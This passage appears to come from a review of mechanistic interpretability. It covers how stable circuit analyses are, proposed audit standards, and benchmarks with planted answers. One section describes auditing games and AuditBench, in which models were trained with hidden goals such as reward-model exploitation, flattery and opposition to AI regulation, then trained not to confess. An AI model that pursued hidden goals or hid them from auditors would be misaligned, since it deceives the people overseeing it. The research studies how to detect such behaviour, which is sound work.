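S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)),

where Y is an output score such as the logit difference, x is the normal prompt, x′ is an altered one, and M_e is what the connection carries. The search averages S over many prompts and keeps the connections with large effects. Méloux and colleagues computed S exactly for GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that many search algorithms use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

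Choosing a cutoff makes this worse. If the cutoff is 0.50, and a connection averages 0.51 on one sample of prompts and 0.49 on the next, it drops out of the circuit even though its estimated effect has barely changed. Méloux and colleagues measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they redrew the prompts at random from the original set, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

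They warn that this instability does not prove that an explanation is unidentifiable. Some of it comes from too few prompts or a poor approximation, and better data or methods could reduce it. Many of their circuits also barely work. On the Mary and John task, the circuits for one Llama model had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Differences between circuits that fail to reproduce a behaviour cannot show that the behaviour has several mechanisms.

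### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what would happen if a company submitted a circuit as evidence to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems. A second competent analyst studying the same model with the same software should be able to reach a compatible conclusion.

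Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and fixed the analysis plan in advance. Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the altered prompts, the score, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations. Of those, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

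A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. Mahale calculated the chance that two randomly chosen analyses would give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1),

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that gave statement c. If six of ten analyses said "early layers" and four said "late layers", F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. In Mahale's study it was 73.2%. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to many components mainly in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

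These figures exaggerate the disagreement about mechanisms because the circuits varied in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit with 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller. Given the sizes Mahale reports, about 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever connections they contained. Size also explains much of the contradiction between the statements about early and late layers. At least 2,692 of the 3,107 analyses behind the most common statement produced circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, whereas the statement about late layers described small circuits.

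Mahale recognised the effect of size on the statements and compared circuits of equal size, both with each other and with randomly chosen connections:

| Pairs compared | Statements differ, circuits found by search | Statements differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The search's circuits are steadier than random ones of the same size, so the search finds something real. The exception is the first row, where random circuits look steadier only because large random circuits touch every component and so all lead to the same statement. The remaining instability is still serious, since between 34% and 58% of pairs gave different statements at each size below 5,000 connections.

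Agreeing on one choice would not eliminate the disagreement between statements. Using the same score throughout helped most, but it only reduced the overall rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. The random sample hardly mattered. The type of ablation and the altered prompts explained most of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either one reduced disagreement by only about 2 to 3 percentage points.

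### Different connections, similar performance

Makou and colleagues kept the analysis fixed and varied the inputs. In their main task, copying, the model should predict "D" after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", whichever words the letters stand for. They used random words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in the training data, plus a control set that mixed the bands. They took three samples for each of these five conditions and extracted a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

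The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In every model, two circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two for different bands. But even circuits for the same band differed a great deal. In the largest model, their average overlap was 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

The differences had little effect on performance. When Makou and colleagues tested circuits on words from other bands, average accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers call this phantom specialisation because the circuits look specialised but don't work differently.

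A negative result like this is convincing only if the method could have detected real specialisation. To test this, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used mainly attention heads for the first rule and MLPs for the second. In these models, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, and adding connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct, though it might miss a subtler difference.

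Some of the evidence for equivalence is weaker than it looks. To measure how well band-specific connections transfer, Makou and colleagues started from the core that all five conditions shared, added further connections from one band's circuit, and compared the gain on other bands with the gain on its own:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the same band

In the largest model, transfer was 97% (0.733/0.756). But a gain of 0.756 is the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper also reports that connections unique to one band contribute almost nothing to closing that gap. The test therefore seems to have added all of the circuit's remaining connections, including many that several bands share, which would make high transfer less surprising.

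In another test, researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one band's prompt to another's, and the model usually gave the first band's answer. This worked best in late layers, and in one model the best was the 23rd of 24. By then the activation may already contain the answer, so the test reveals little about how the model found it.

Whole circuits also transferred less well in one direction. In the largest model, circuits extracted from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. That is plausible, and the asymmetry mostly reversed on a second task, subject–verb agreement, but a 20-point gap still means the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

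### Scoring connections or components

The choice between edge-level and source-level scoring greatly affects how complete a circuit looks. Suppose an attention head sends its output to twenty later components and the search selects two of those connections. Edge-level scoring keeps those two intact and ablates the other eighteen, while source-level scoring keeps all twenty because the head belongs to the circuit.

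Makou and colleagues used both edge-level and source-level scoring on the core that all five conditions shared. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was 12% to 62% with edge-level scoring and 51% to 99% with source-level scoring. In the largest model, the difference was 85 percentage points. Most of the performance measured with source-level scoring came through connections the search had left out.

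They recommend edge-level scoring as the main measure, with source-level results as an upper bound. This is right for anyone who publishes a diagram of connections. Someone who claims only that a set of heads is enough for a task can reasonably use source-level scoring, but shouldn't present particular connections between the heads as established.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale uses the two-name task to reply to Makou and colleagues. If different circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of Mahale's circuits agreed about whether a prompt came out right 60.3% of the time, but nearly all of that was what chance would produce. Mahale measured the rest with Cohen's kappa,

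κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was 0.015 overall, and below 0.05 at every circuit size.

The studies differ in several ways that bear on this result:

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main variation | Analysis choices | Word frequency |
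| Model and task | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Five Pythia models, mainly copying |
| Search method | Mostly fast approximations that score connections separately | ACDC, which removes connections one at a time |
| Connections per circuit | 10 to 10,000 | About 400 to 3,600 |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, depending on size | Mostly 88% to 96%, except in the smallest model |
| Main test of equivalence | Same prompts right and wrong | Similar accuracy on other inputs |

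Many of Mahale's circuits hardly do the task. A third of them had only 10 connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Circuits performing at chance will disagree about which prompts they get right. The search method may be partly responsible. In the larger models, the circuits Makou and colleagues found with a fast approximation called EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

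Poor circuits can't explain the low kappa at the largest sizes, where accuracy reached 95%, but the two studies may not conflict here. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models. If two circuits are each right 88% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of prompts. At 96% accuracy they will agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore close to what unrelated errors would give, and a kappa as low as Mahale's could easily occur in Makou and colleagues' data too. Similar accuracy shows that circuits are interchangeable for getting the task right, but not that they fail for the same reasons. Zhang and colleagues' tests of the indirect object circuit also showed that this second requirement is harder to meet.

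An experiment could separate these possibilities. Pythia-160m is a good candidate because Makou and colleagues have studied its copying, and Mahale has planned a replication on it with the indirect object task. Researchers would run both tasks with both kinds of search, varying the analysis choices and the inputs together. They would compare only circuits of equal size that recover, say, 90% of the model's accuracy with edge-level scoring. They would then test each pair on the same new prompts, including many on which the model fails or nearly fails.

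A comparison of two circuits should use each circuit's logit difference as well as whether its answer was right. It should also measure how well each circuit agrees with itself across runs, because a single circuit may give different answers on two runs when an ablation takes its replacement values from randomly chosen prompts. Two circuits are functionally equivalent on the tested prompts if they agree with each other as well as each agrees with itself, but not if they agree only in average accuracy.

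Two functionally equivalent explanations could describe two mechanisms in the model, or the same mechanism in two ways. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that settled a similar question. Both halves of a brain region had activity that predicted the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The halves were therefore partly redundant, and each could restore the other.

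Given two circuits for the same behaviour, researchers could ablate the connections unique to one, then those unique to the other, then both sets. If the model can do the task after either ablation but not after both, it probably has redundant routes. If it can still do the task after both, the differing connections are not essential, and the mechanism lies in what the circuits share or elsewhere in the network. Makou and colleagues agree that only ablations aimed at several circuits at once could show whether the model itself has independent routes.

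### Proposals for shared standards

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop standards for auditing results, because people who work in medicine or finance cannot tell which interpretability claims to trust. Both accounts of group composition passed peer review. Peer review also usually ends at publication, but useful criticism continues to appear in forum comments and chat servers. For example, someone retested the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing and reported that it recovered only fractions of the original logit differences, but did so in a comment that readers of the paper might never find.

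Lan and colleagues propose continuous review on a shared platform, where researchers could add replications, failed experiments and corrections at any time. Recurring lessons would become short guidelines that people could challenge and revise. The platform would also record what each claim depends on, so that when an assumption fails, it would warn readers about everything that relies on that assumption. They compare the guidelines to a biological standard that lists the minimum information needed to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment.

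An invented medical study illustrates how an audit could work. Its researchers claim to have found the components that make a model label a patient's description as urgent, measuring success by the probability of "urgent". The auditors reproduce the results, then switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", and several components no longer seem important. This could happen because the probability of "urgent" also depends on the logits of other labels. If a model gives three labels equal logits, "urgent" has a probability of one third. An intervention that only eliminates the third label raises this to one half, although the model is no better at deciding between the other two.

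Hu and colleagues are more concerned with how researchers reason, and two of their principles bear directly on identifiability. First, researchers should treat the unit of explanation, such as a head, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis, because a method that looks for circuits will return circuits even if the important structure is something else. Second, they should look for what stays the same across training runs, inputs and methods, and then reconsider their original unit. In the copying experiments, individual connections changed between extractions, while the two-step copying mechanism remained largely within the shared core. On this view, the mechanism is a better unit of explanation than the exact list of connections.

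Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to report uncertainty, as researchers in other sciences do. They suggest redrawing the prompts at least 100 times and treating an average overlap of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also want researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes when the ablation changes.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee. They delete prompts at random many times, run the search on what remains, and keep only components that appear in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits. Suppose each prompt has probability p of being deleted, and someone changes r prompts in the original set. With probability p^r, a random deletion removes all the changed prompts, and the search then returns the same circuit as before. The changes can therefore shift a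 component's share by at most 1 − p^r. The component keeps a majority as long as

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, their usual settings for image models, the right side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. With larger datasets, guarantees covered up to 59 changed examples. On the indirect object task, the certified circuit for GPT-2 small needed 13% of the model's connections to reach full accuracy, while the standard search needed 30%. On a shifted set of prompts, the certified circuit needed 49%, which is still a large share of the model for an explanation.

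The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the search method, the ablation or the score, which are among the choices Mahale varied. It also establishes only that a circuit is stable, not that it is correct, since a search that always made the same mistake would still produce a certified circuit. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

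Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide it into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real mechanism. A broad feature in a small sparse autoencoder may likewise split into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, and researchers tend to see this as a failure to find the true features. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

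This view fits the group composition dispute well, because matrices and cosets are compatible descriptions of related structure. It helps less when two accounts make incompatible predictions at the same level. If one predicts that ablating a head will stop the model from finding the recipient's name and the other predicts that it won't, at least one is wrong, whatever the researchers' purposes.

### Whether standards are premature

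Some researchers would object that the field is too young for standards, that its methods change too quickly, or that formal rules would discourage unusual work. Others would say that practical results are enough, so a steering vector that works needs no audit. Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define "works" and check that the test resembles real use. They want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and expect those for broad methods like activation patching to outlast those for particular tools. They also say nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and they have not yet gathered users for their platform.

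They accept that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The study in their medical example had sound prompts and baselines and reproducible results, but its choice of score invalidated its conclusion. An auditor whose checklist did not include the score would have approved the study. Hu and colleagues similarly want researchers to apply their principles repeatedly as evidence comes in, rather than treat them as a static checklist.

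The experiments support this caution about pass marks. In all five Pythia models, the average overlap between circuits for the same word band was below 0.8, so a pass mark of 0.8 would probably have labelled them unstable, even though most performed well and transferred broadly. High overlap can also mislead. If all researchers used the same search method, ablation and score, their circuits would agree more often, but partly because they would share the same errors.

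Mahale also proposes a threshold. A provider would list every defensible way of doing the analysis, run them all, and submit a claim only if at least, say, 80% of them produced it. This spares the regulator from deciding which analysis is correct. But a provider could raise the percentage by leaving out inconvenient methods, and padding the list with methods that produce useless circuits would lower it for everyone. Mahale requires a citation for each option, which makes it harder to invent methods but doesn't stop providers from choosing which existing ones to list. In Mahale's data, even the vaguest statement, which had only two possible versions, reached just 73%.

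Requiring papers to report details is easier to justify than requiring them to meet a threshold. Mahale published the number of circuits at each size, how their accuracy varied with size, and how many analyses each score had eliminated. Readers can work out from these figures that size accounts for much of the disagreement and that many of the circuits could barely do the task. A paper that gave only the 73.2% and the 4% would have satisfied a requirement to report a stability score but misled readers.

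## Testing methods on models with known answers

Several analyses of an ordinary network can agree and still all be wrong, and researchers have no known answer to check them against. They therefore also test methods on networks they build themselves, or on synthetic activations, where they know the answer because they put it there. If a method misses that answer, researchers can tell that it failed, but a method that finds it might still fail on answers that nobody planted.

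### Circuits written in advance

Tracr, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, compiles short programs into transformer weights. Given a program that counts how often each token appears, for example, it produces a transformer that runs that program. Researchers therefore know which algorithm the transformer runs, unlike with an ordinary network. They can run a circuit-finding method on the transformer and count how many of the program's connections the method finds and how many it wrongly adds.

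Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, and the network does nothing else. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow Tracr's circuits, aiming for known circuits with realistic weights. During training, they copied activations between runs and penalised the network when its output differed from what the program would give after the same swap. For example, if the program has a variable for "this name has occurred before", changing the component assigned to that variable should affect the output in the same way as changing the variable. The resulting weights and activations resemble those of ordinary transformers, though each network still does only one small task.

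### Features written in advance

An SAE sees only activations, so researchers can test one without any network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from a known list of 16,384 features:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant. Only about 34 features are present in a typical activation. The vectors have 768 dimensions, so the directions must overlap, as they would under superposition. Some features can occur only with a parent feature, as a golden retriever is always a dog.

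The SAE trains on these activations without access to the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then pair each SAE direction w_j with a different true direction d_i, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity, and average |w_j · d_i| over the pairs. They also treat each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best. The detector's F1 score combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the true feature's occurrences that it detects. A perfect score is 1.

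These scores reveal failures that reconstruction error can miss. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength. An SAE can store their sum as a single direction and reconstruct them perfectly, but that direction has a similarity of only 0.71 to either feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a less obvious case in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit what the previous choices left unexplained. These SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five types tested but were poor at recovering the true features. When the same number of features had to share fewer dimensions, the SAEs reconstructed activations better but recovered the true features less well, because the extra overlap gave them more ways to fit the activations with the wrong features.

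The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.97. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails on these artificial activations is unlikely to work on a real model, because the activations are sums of directions, as SAEs assume. This is mostly right, but the test could be harder than a real model in some ways. They estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has.

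They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training rather than the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs would struggle even if that assumption were true. If real models also violate it, better SAEs would solve only part of the problem.

Several of the results match what researchers had already seen in language models. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations from the first part of their dictionary alone as well as from the whole dictionary, recovered features well but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, and probes outperformed SAEs. The agreement is encouraging, but researchers knew these patterns in advance. A new SAE design that outperformed existing ones on artificial activations first and then on a language model would be stronger evidence.

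*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same artificial features to check the scores that researchers use on real models. One score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on examples in which every doctor is male. Researchers ablate the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations and added some broken ones and a perfect one made from the true directions. When Chanin ablated many features at once, SAEs that recovered the true features less well tended to score higher.

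Results on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, also gave reason to distrust the score. With 500 features ablated, the score fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training made them worse. Chanin could not check every score on artificial activations, since some need features with meanings in natural language.

### A shared benchmark for circuits and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare methods on the same models, tasks and scores. It uses four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true mechanism in any of these models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model with a planted circuit for the Mary and John task, following the InterpBench approach.

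In the circuit track, each method proposes circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. If f(k) is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. A method whose circuits match the model at every size gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Suppose another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 up to half the model's size and 1 after that. Its CPR is 1.25 and its CMD is 0.25. CPR ranks the second method higher because higher is better, while CMD ranks the first higher because it measures distance from the model. CPR suits someone looking for the components that help with a task, and CMD suits someone who wants to explain what the model does, including what it does badly.

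EAP-IG-inputs, a version of edge attribution patching that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, did best on average. One model has a planted circuit, so the results also allow a rough test of whether a method's success on that model predicts its success on models without one. The score for the planted circuit is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a false one, so guessing would give about 0.5.

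| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns what to ablate | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP with activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
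| Information flow routes, which make no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

All three columns are for the Mary and John task. Ten methods have scores in every column, and their ranking on the planted circuit correlates at about 0.65 with their ranking on Qwen-2.5 and at about zero with their ranking on GPT-2 small. Exact patching causes much of the disagreement, since it came last on the planted circuit and first on GPT-2 small. Without it, the correlation with the GPT-2 small ranking is about 0.35.

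This is weak evidence of transfer, but the comparison is imperfect. The planted circuit tests whether a method found the right connections, while CMD tests whether the circuit behaves like the model. Using average activations may have worsened EAP's CMD partly because the benchmark evaluates circuits with activations from another input. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. A fairer test would plant several circuits and compute both scores on each.

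The second track tests whether a method can locate a variable in an activation. For two-digit addition, the proposed variable is the carry from the ones column, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a researcher replaces the first carry with the second while the model is computing 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The researcher chooses where to intervene and which directions to replace, and the score is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

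Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to make such swaps work, did best overall. SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in an activation. But every method did poorly on the carry. Distributed alignment search scored 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1, and the methods were at chance on Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues note that these models may not have a carry variable. A failure on an ordinary model can therefore mean either that the method is bad or that the hypothesis is wrong. Planting the variable in the model would remove this ambiguity.

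*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, to which four teams had submitted ten methods by November 2025. One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods and raised the best CPR for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task from 2.30 to 2.43. At 2.43, the circuits on average favour the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does, so this improvement took them further from the model's behaviour. The best CMD on the same task was already 0.02, which leaves almost no room to improve.

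Results did not always carry over even between ordinary models. One new method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. Tests on an ordinary model can therefore mislead researchers, as can tests on a model with a planted circuit.

In the variable track, adding nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search raised its average score for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%, but did not help it locate the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues had demonstrated this problem with random networks.

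### A model with a hidden goal

Safety researchers also want to find goals and tendencies, which do not correspond to a known list of connections. They test methods for this on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. A simple example is a model trained to play Taboo by helping the user guess a secret word without saying it. The researchers know the word, so they can check whether a tool recovers it from the model's activations.

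In 2025 Anthropic ran a more realistic auditing game. It trained a model with a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. The model had learned about errors that reward models supposedly make, and it exploited them. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model.

Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the planted goal. Their methods included SAEs, searching the training data and prompts designed to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the goal. This shows that people can uncover a planted goal without being told what to look for. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the successful teams also had training data that discussed the errors the model was exploiting. To measure reliably what the weights added,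 the organisers would have needed teams with the data but not the weights, and more teams than a single game provides.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of test repeatable by using an AI agent instead of human teams and 56 models instead of one. The researchers trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, loyalty to a particular country, or opposition to AI regulation. They later repeated the work on a Qwen model.

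Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour (transcript distillation) and others on invented documents about it (synthetic document fine-tuning). They then trained the models not to confess, again with two methods, which gave four versions of each behaviour. Before this second stage, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of direct questions, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. The more effective method, KTO, reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

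The investigating agent can always chat with the model and set its system prompt. It keeps a research log and a list of possible hidden behaviours, then submits up to ten guesses at the end. Another language model judges whether any of them is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on each model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. It found flattery easily, because the target model flattered people in nearly every conversation, but it often missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations. The two best tools raised the success rate above 50%, and neither used the model's internals. One had the target model write messages as the user, and the other had it continue text outside the usual chat format. In both, a helper model first wrote a varied set of prompts, so the agent received many samples at once.

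Tools that use the model's internals had mixed results, with activation oracles doing best. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent did better with an oracle than without one on 8 of the 14 behaviours. For opposition to AI regulation, its success rate rose from 0% to 88%. But these models were among the easier ones to audit, and elsewhere the oracles' answers were sometimes too general or noisy to help. SAEs and the logit lens helped less, although SAEs occasionally indicated the answer directly. In one case, the most active features on ordinary prompts concerned AI governance and oversight, and the agent then found that the model opposed regulation.

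Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The agent might use a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as the answer.

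Some of this gap may come from hindsight. A judge that knows the true behaviour can spot relevant clues in the output that an investigator without that knowledge would reasonably ignore. The gap also depends on the agent. A better investigator might get more from the same SAE features, so the ranking of tools may not hold for a human or a later model.

The scoring is also generous, because one correct guess out of ten counts as a success and the nine wrong ones carry no penalty. In a real audit, investigating nine wrong guesses would waste a lot of time, and the auditor might also have to conclude that there is nothing hidden to find.

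### Reading a single step of thought

Other tests use problems whose intermediate steps are known, without planting a behaviour. WorkspaceBench, from autumn 2026, has 3,356 questions in 27 families on topics including safety and logical reasoning. It measures how well tools that turn activations into text, such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, report the intermediate variables in a model's computation.

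To mark such an answer, someone has to know what the model computed. For the question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" is the obvious intermediate step, but the model might instead have memorised a direct link between webs and eight. In Anthropic's experiment with the Jacobian lens, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6, which is the kind of evidence that would justify marking "spider" as correct.

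A tool may also reconstruct the question from the activations and solve it itself, a known problem with activation oracles. On some earlier tests, tools of this kind could do well without access to the activations if they had roughly the same knowledge as the target model. A simple control is to give the tool's language model only the original text and see how much worse it does. Questions on which the target model makes an unusual mistake would be a better test, because a tool that solved the problem itself would report an intermediate step that the target model didn't use.

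*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested whether such tools could report a model's reasoning while it solved a maths problem without writing anything down. For openly available natural language autoencoders, the answer was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

### Whether planted answers resemble natural ones

All these tests are useful for ruling methods out. If an SAE cannot recover features from artificial sums of directions, or an auditing tool misses a behaviour deliberately trained into a model, researchers need a good explanation for the failure before they trust the method on something harder. Success is more difficult to interpret because planted answers may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

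A researcher who plants a behaviour in a model starts with a clear description of it. Each AuditBench behaviour can be described in a sentence, and a judge can tell whether a guess matches. A tendency that emerges from ordinary training may have no such description. It could be a collection of loosely related habits, and two careful investigators might describe it differently. Planting behaviours in different ways helps, but doesn't remove this difference.

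Planting a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject also shifts the model's activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Amplifying that shift and adding it to the activations can make the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. Researchers may therefore think a tool has detected a hidden behaviour when it has only detected the subject of the training data.

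In one of AuditBench's successes, the agent investigated a model that had learned to give only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write messages as a user, the model wrote "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems", because its training conversations involved such users. The agent then sent similar messages and saw the behaviour change. The discovery was real and the method sensible, but the method depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. A model that had come to favour certain users through ordinary training might not imitate them so readily.

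In the benchmark's own results, models trained on documents were substantially easier to audit than models trained on conversations, even when the hidden behaviour was the same. Stronger training against confession made models harder to audit. So a tool's success rate reflects both the behaviour and how it was planted, and nobody knows which of the four versions is closest to a natural behaviour.

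Researchers can mix the planted material with a large amount of ordinary training data, which should make the traces fainter. The traces are also realistic for some threats. A model that an attacker secretly fine-tuned to be loyal to them would resemble a model organism, so tools that find planted loyalties should help detect it. They may be much less useful for detecting a goal that nobody intended to create.

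In one of the 42 tasks in *WeightBench* (2026), an AI agent has to compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and work out which concept the data taught it, without running the model. This approach suits a developer who has both versions and suspects a particular round of training, but it helps little with a tendency that developed gradually over all of training.

Any fixed benchmark also becomes easier to beat without better methods. This is a particular problem for AuditBench because its 14 behaviours are public and the agent has ten guesses. An agent that knew the list could name ten behaviours without investigating and be right for 10/14, or 71%, of the models, far more than with chat alone. Researchers can prevent this by planting new behaviours for each important test and keeping them secret. Mueller and colleagues take similar precautions. Their private test sentences contain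 names and objects that are missing from the public ones, and they chose two of their tasks because researchers had hardly studied them.

There is little direct evidence that results on models with known answers transfer to ordinary models. The best evidence is the agreement between artificial activations and language models on general patterns among SAEs. For circuits, the ranking of methods on one planted circuit predicted their ranking on one ordinary model fairly well, but hardly at all on another. For auditing, even two planted tests gave different results for SAEs, which helped people in the 2025 game but did little for AuditBench's agent. The tests differed in so many other ways that the difference in results may be due more to the investigators than to SAEs.

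A better test would use problems that developers discovered in ordinary models by other means, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. Researchers would rank the auditing tools on planted behaviours, record the ranking, and then give the same tools to investigators who did not know what was wrong with the ordinary models. They would need several such models, and some harmless ones for comparison. It would be difficult to use AI agents as the investigators, because their training data may include news reports about the problems.

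## Whether better sparse autoencoder scores meant better tools

Sparse autoencoders are the field's clearest test of whether a method's own scores predict how useful it is. Anthropic researchers published an influential version in October 2023. Over the next year, several groups designed new versions and judged them mostly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. Few people compared sparse autoencoders with simple methods on tasks other than reconstruction until early 2025, when the simple methods usually did better.

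### What training rewards

An SAE rebuilds an activation h as ĥ = Dz + b, where D is the dictionary, z holds the feature strengths and b is a constant. The original training objective is to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer or weaker features but more error. Some later designs limit the number of active features directly.

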